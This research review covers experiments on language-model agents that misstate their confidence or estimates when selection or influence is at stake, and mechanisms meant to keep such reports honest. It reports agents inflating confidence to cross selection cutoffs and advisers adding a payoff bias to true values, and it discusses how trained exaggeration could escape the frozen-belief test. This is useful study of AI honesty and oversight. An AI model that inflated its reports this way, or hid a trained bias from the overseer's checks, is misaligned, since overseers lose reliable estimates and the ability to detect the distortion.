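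When confidence decided selection, agents reported confidence an average of 0.218 higher than in the neutral condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% reported a number above the cutoff. Adding the Brier score reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still reported a number above the cutoff.

The frozen number is only a proxy for the agent's belief. Even in the neutral condition, the second answer differed from the first by 0.185 on average. This variation makes a single agent's overstatement hard to measure, but it doesn't explain why reports rose when selection was at stake.

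### Why a score fails near a cutoff

Suppose an agent's belief is a distance d below the cutoff, selection is worth b, and the Brier score has a weight of η. Overstating by d lowers the expected score by ηd², so crossing the cutoff pays whenever

b > ηd²

When the weight η is 1, an agent five points below the cutoff loses 0.0025 by lying to cross it. A weight of 100 raises that loss to 0.25, but an agent half a point below would still lose only 0.0025. However large the weight is, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by lying.

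In the experiment, b and η were both 1, so an agent gained by crossing the cutoff, however far below it the agent was. Almost half the agents still did not cross when they could earn the Brier score. They may not have worked out that they would gain, since 75.3% crossed when the researchers gave agents their rivals' reports and a tool that listed the expected payoff of each allowed report. More capable models might therefore exaggerate more when the Brier score is the reward.

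This experiment tests selection rather than averaging, and the two create different incentives. Suppose a perfect Brier score is worth 1, and an overseer averages the reports of five raters. If a rater's gain from influence rises in proportion to the average, from nothing at 0% to 0.01 at 100%, the rater does best by overstating by only a tenth of a percentage point. If a cutoff decides who gets the 0.01 instead, an agent up to ten points below the cutoff gains by overstating enough to reach it. The rise of 0.218 therefore can't serve as an estimate of how much agents would exaggerate when their reports are averaged.

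However, many averages feed into a decision with a cutoff. Suppose a developer may release a system only if the panel's average risk is at most 20, and the average is 20.5. A rater on a panel of five who wants the release can secure it by lowering her report by 2.5 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Charging agents for the places they take

Zhou and colleagues tested two payments that remove the gain from being selected. The first is Boutilier's compensation rule. The second, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, extends that rule by rewarding a selected agent if its result turns out to be relevant and charging it for the value that the other agents' results lose because it took part.

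Suppose agents compete for one place and a relevant result is worth one point. An agent believes its result has a 60% chance of being relevant, and its rival reports 70%. If the agent reports 71%, it takes the place and expects to earn 0.60 points from its result, but it loses 0.70 for displacing the rival. That is a net loss of 0.10, and its expected score also falls by 0.0121. Under the simple compensation rule, it would lose only the 0.0121. The larger loss makes an agent that miscalculates its payoff slightly less likely to cross the cutoff.

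Checking every result would be expensive, so the mechanism checks a random sample, including results that the coordinator did not select, and scales up the payments that depend on a check to match. If it checks one result in ten, those payments are ten times as large. Expected pay stays the same, but actual pay varies more. On the web task, its variance was 15 times as high as with full checking.

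The table shows the results for actual language models. The last column is the average distance between the final report and the frozen confidence.

| Payment | Tool that lists payoffs | Agents crossing the cutoff | Distance from frozen confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral condition) | No | 0% | 0.185 |
| Selection only | No | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Selection and Brier score | No | 51.6% | 0.225 |
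| Selection and Brier score | Yes | 75.3% | 0.325 |
| Compensation rule | Yes | 2.1% | 0.007 |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.8% | 0.014 |

With the compensation rule, the coordinator's selection exactly matched the one that the frozen confidences implied for 92.5% of queries. The match rate was 85.5% with audited pivot scoring and zero with the Brier score alone.

These are good results, but the tool made the task easy, because a model could find its best report by picking the highest payoff from a list. The tests without the tool included neither compensated payment, so they don't show whether models would understand the payments from a description. Both payments are also sensitive to errors about an agent's stake. In a simulation where the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, the share of selections that matched the agents' beliefs fell from 100% to 46.5% with audited pivot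 scoring and to about 15% with the compensation rule.

Other simulations suggest that exaggeration leads to worse decisions. Six specialist agents diagnosed database faults, and a program chose whichever report maximized each agent's payoff. Diagnosis succeeded in 62.7% of cases when agents earned the Brier score and the gain from selection, compared with 90.7% under audited pivot scoring. On the web task, the DeepSeek agents had by far the most accurate beliefs, yet the program's reports for them were furthest from those beliefs under the Brier score. This shows that well-calibrated beliefs don't guarantee honest reports. It doesn't show that DeepSeek is more strategic, because the distance depends on how far a belief is from the cutoff.

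An agent can occasionally gain influence by understating its confidence. In the model in *The Confidence Game*, an agent that finds a task easy can gain by reporting low confidence, but only if the user reads low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. In equilibrium, this requires the user to think the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

### Debaters who both expect to win

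Models can also be far too confident without any apparent strategy. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between ten language models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last, although the two sides' chances should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their final chance of winning at 75% or higher.

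The opponent could not see these ratings, so a model had no reason to bluff. In another version, models debated copies of themselves, and their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. When both debaters could see each other's ratings, it rose from 63.5% to 74.2%. If the models had been trying to intimidate their opponents, the visible ratings should have been higher than the hidden ones. The results therefore suggest overconfidence rather than strategic exaggeration, at least for these models, which date from early 2025 or before. Telling the models that their chance of winning was 50% lowered the first rating to 50%, but it still rose to 57.1% by the end.

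Whether this overconfidence distorts an average depends on how the organiser combines the ratings. If both debaters claim 83%, the second's claim implies a 17% chance for the first, and the two estimates average 50%. If they claim 90% and 76%, the average for the first debater is 57%. Equal overconfidence cancels out when the debaters are on opposite sides, but it would not on a panel of judges who all lean the same way.

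Some debate systems use stated confidence to decide how much each agent's answer counts. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a small model answer questions, exchange answers and revise them over several rounds, then take a majority vote. In the theory they use, debate leaves the expected belief in the correct answer unchanged if agents weight all answers equally, but raises it if agents give more weight to more confident answers and those answers are more often correct.

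The researchers trained agents to meet this condition by rewarding correct answers and scoring their stated confidence with a logarithmic rule. On a set of difficult science questions, one model got 35.0% right with this method, compared with 33.9% in ordinary debate and 33.5% when the copies simply voted.

These agents earned nothing from influence itself. If they did, the condition might fail. Suppose five agents each state a confidence of 5 out of 10, and one then raises its number to 10. Its share of the weight rises from 20% to 33%. If the others do the same, each agent's share returns to 20%, and no one can use stated confidence to identify the better answers. If agents with wrong answers exaggerate more than the rest, the wrong answers gain weight.

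If a system averaged stated probabilities weighted by stated confidence, an agent could exaggerate its probability, its confidence, or both. Suppose four agents report a risk of 30 and the fifth reports 80, all with a confidence of 5, so the average is 40. The fifth can raise the average to about 47 by claiming a confidence of 10, and to about 53 by also reporting a risk of 100.

### Models that add their bias to the truth

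The closest evidence on numerical estimates comes from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as advisers. The researchers showed a model a number between 0 and 1 and asked it to send a message to a receiver who wanted to know that number. The prompt said the model's own payoff would be highest if the receiver settled on that number plus a fixed bias, between 0 and 0.12. The researchers collected almost 40,000 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

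The models typically reported the true number plus the bias in their payoff rule. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Without a bias, the models reported the exact truth. The reports were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its payoff.

This is a simple way to exaggerate, and a receiver who has a record of past messages and true numbers can subtract the bias. When both sides are strategic, economic theory predicts that the sender will give only a vague range, such as "between 0.26 and 1" when the bias is 0.12. When the prompt told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the four reasoning models stated a correct one in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. None used the ranges unprompted. Doing so would not have helped them, because the receiver in this test learned from the record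 how to interpret each model's messages.

The benchmark has one adviser and no panel, but it is easy to work out what the same habit would do to an average. If each rater i reports the truth plus a bias bᵢ, then

average report = truth + (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n

Suppose five models all have the information that the true risk is 30, and one has the goal of raising the average to 42. If it reports 42 and the others report 30, the average is only 32.4. To bring the average to 42, it would have to report 90. A model that reports 42 adds its 12-point bias once instead of five times, so it exaggerates far less than a fully strategic rater would.

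If all five models have a target of 42 and report 42, the average and the median are both 42. No model can get closer to its target by changing its report, so reporting the target is also an equilibrium. This case is realistic because a panel may consist of copies of one model or of models with the same instructions.

Opposite biases have the reverse effect. Suppose the truth is 30, and two of the models aim for an average of 42, one for 30 and two for 18. If each reports its target, the average is 30. If all are fully strategic, as in the model of Li and colleagues, they report 100, 100, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 40. On a divided panel, an overseer would therefore get a more accurate average from models that merely add their bias than from models that work out their best response.

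### Are models honest when honesty pays?

If models do work out their best response, the choice of rule matters more. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked jobs, high schools or nurseries on behalf of applicants. Under deferred acceptance, a matching rule that gives applicants no reason to misreport, the models ranked honestly 95% of the time in two test markets, versus about 55% for people in a comparable experiment.

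Under the Boston rule, which can reward applicants for ranking a safer choice first, the models often misreported, and those that did tended to get a better match. But incentives did not fully explain how honest they were. Under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule, meaning that misreporting can't improve an applicant's match, Gemini's rate of honest rankings was mostly between 70% and 90%. The models sometimes named a rule and its best strategy unprompted, so they may have been recalling textbooks. Such recall would help with the median, whose resistance to misreporting is also a textbook result, but it may not help with an unfamiliar rule.

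Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a sharper difference between two models in an auction where honest bidding is always a best strategy. The winner bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. Misreporting could not earn the bidder anything, so these bids look like errors rather than strategy. The right bidder won every auction with both models, so checking only who won would have missed the difference.

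No published study seems to have given language models targets and compared their reports under the mean and the median, as the experiments in Milan and Karlsruhe did with people. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In its benchmark, a model sees everyone else's ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could cast to find those that would help it. But the benchmark covers voting rules such as plurality and Borda rather than averages or medians of numbers, and the paper gives only the program's reference results, with none from language models.

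A simple experiment to test this is still missing. Researchers could give panels of five models the targets 5, 10, 20, 35 and 90, tell half the panels that the result is the mean of their reports and the other half that it is the median, and let the models revise their reports. Theory predicts reports of 0, 0, 0, 75 and 100 under the mean. If the models instead report their targets under both rules, averaging does not yet lead them to exaggerate.

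### Panels of AI judges

Most AI judges that grade other models are given no reason to push the average score up or down, so research on panels of them deals mainly with errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), panels of three judges based on different models had 37.0% less bias than a single judge when rating sentiment, and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Adding a fourth and fifth judge helped little.

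In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) compared ways of combining scores from 13 open models acting as judges, after replacing up to half of the scores with faulty ones. The faults imitated real failures, such as a score of zero on every criterion when software cannot read a judge's output. In one multilingual test, the software could not read the smallest judge's output for a third of the prompts.

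The geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the mean when the faults scrambled a judge's scores across several criteria. It had a much larger advantage when faulty scores were far outside the scale, but an organiser could simply reject those. When the scores contained only ordinary random noise, the mean was best.

None of this shows how judges would respond to an incentive, because a strategic judge would adapt to the overseer's rule and an injected fault does not. The geometric median is not strategyproof when there are several criteria.

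The same limit applies to *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation that takes the median of three AI judges' scores. If two judges accept a claim and the third rejects it, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The researchers recalculated 168,383 panel scores with the mean to see how much the choice of rule matters, but the judges had already given their scores. The test excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test and takes the mean of the other two. This removes an obvious conflict of interest but raises each remaining judge's weight to a half.

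*VoirDire* (2026) deals with biases that all the judges share, such as favoring long, fluent or neatly formatted answers. It changes these features while trying to keep the answer's quality the same, and measures how each judge's score changes. It then uses each judge's sensitivity to adjust and weight the scores. This reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

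An overseer could similarly look for strategic reports by keeping the answer fixed and changing what the judge stands to gain, as Zhou and colleagues did with their frozen results.

### What would training add?

In the experiments on strategic reports, researchers told the models in their prompts what they stood to gain. Training could produce stronger effects, because it reinforces whatever reports earn a reward, even if the model never reasons about influence. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections. The study found the Borda count, which standard RLHF resembles, comparatively easy to manipulate.

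Agents trained to be selected would probably quickly learn to exaggerate, since crossing the cutoff brings the whole reward. Training one agent to move an average gives a weaker signal, because on a panel of five, overstating by one point moves the average by only 0.2. But if all five agents are copies of the same model, training changes them together, and a habit of overstating by one point moves both the average and the median by a full point.

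A trained habit would also be harder to detect. The frozen-belief test compares a model's reports with and without an incentive. A model that has learned to overstate everywhere would do so both when it first states its confidence and in the neutral condition, so the comparison might show no difference. Its reports would look like the debaters' honest overconfidence. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare the model's reports with those of a version from before the training, and check both against known outcomes.

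Training agents to agree would push their reports the other way, toward the conformity that arises when an overseer rewards raters for matching each other. The panel's scores would then be close together, and an overseer could mistake that agreement for strong evidence.

A developer could create this problem by accident. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents' confidence on known correct answers. For questions without an answer key, a developer might use the panel's majority answer instead. The scoring rule would still reward honest probabilities, but an agent's confidence would measure how likely the panel is to agree with it rather than how likely it is to be right.
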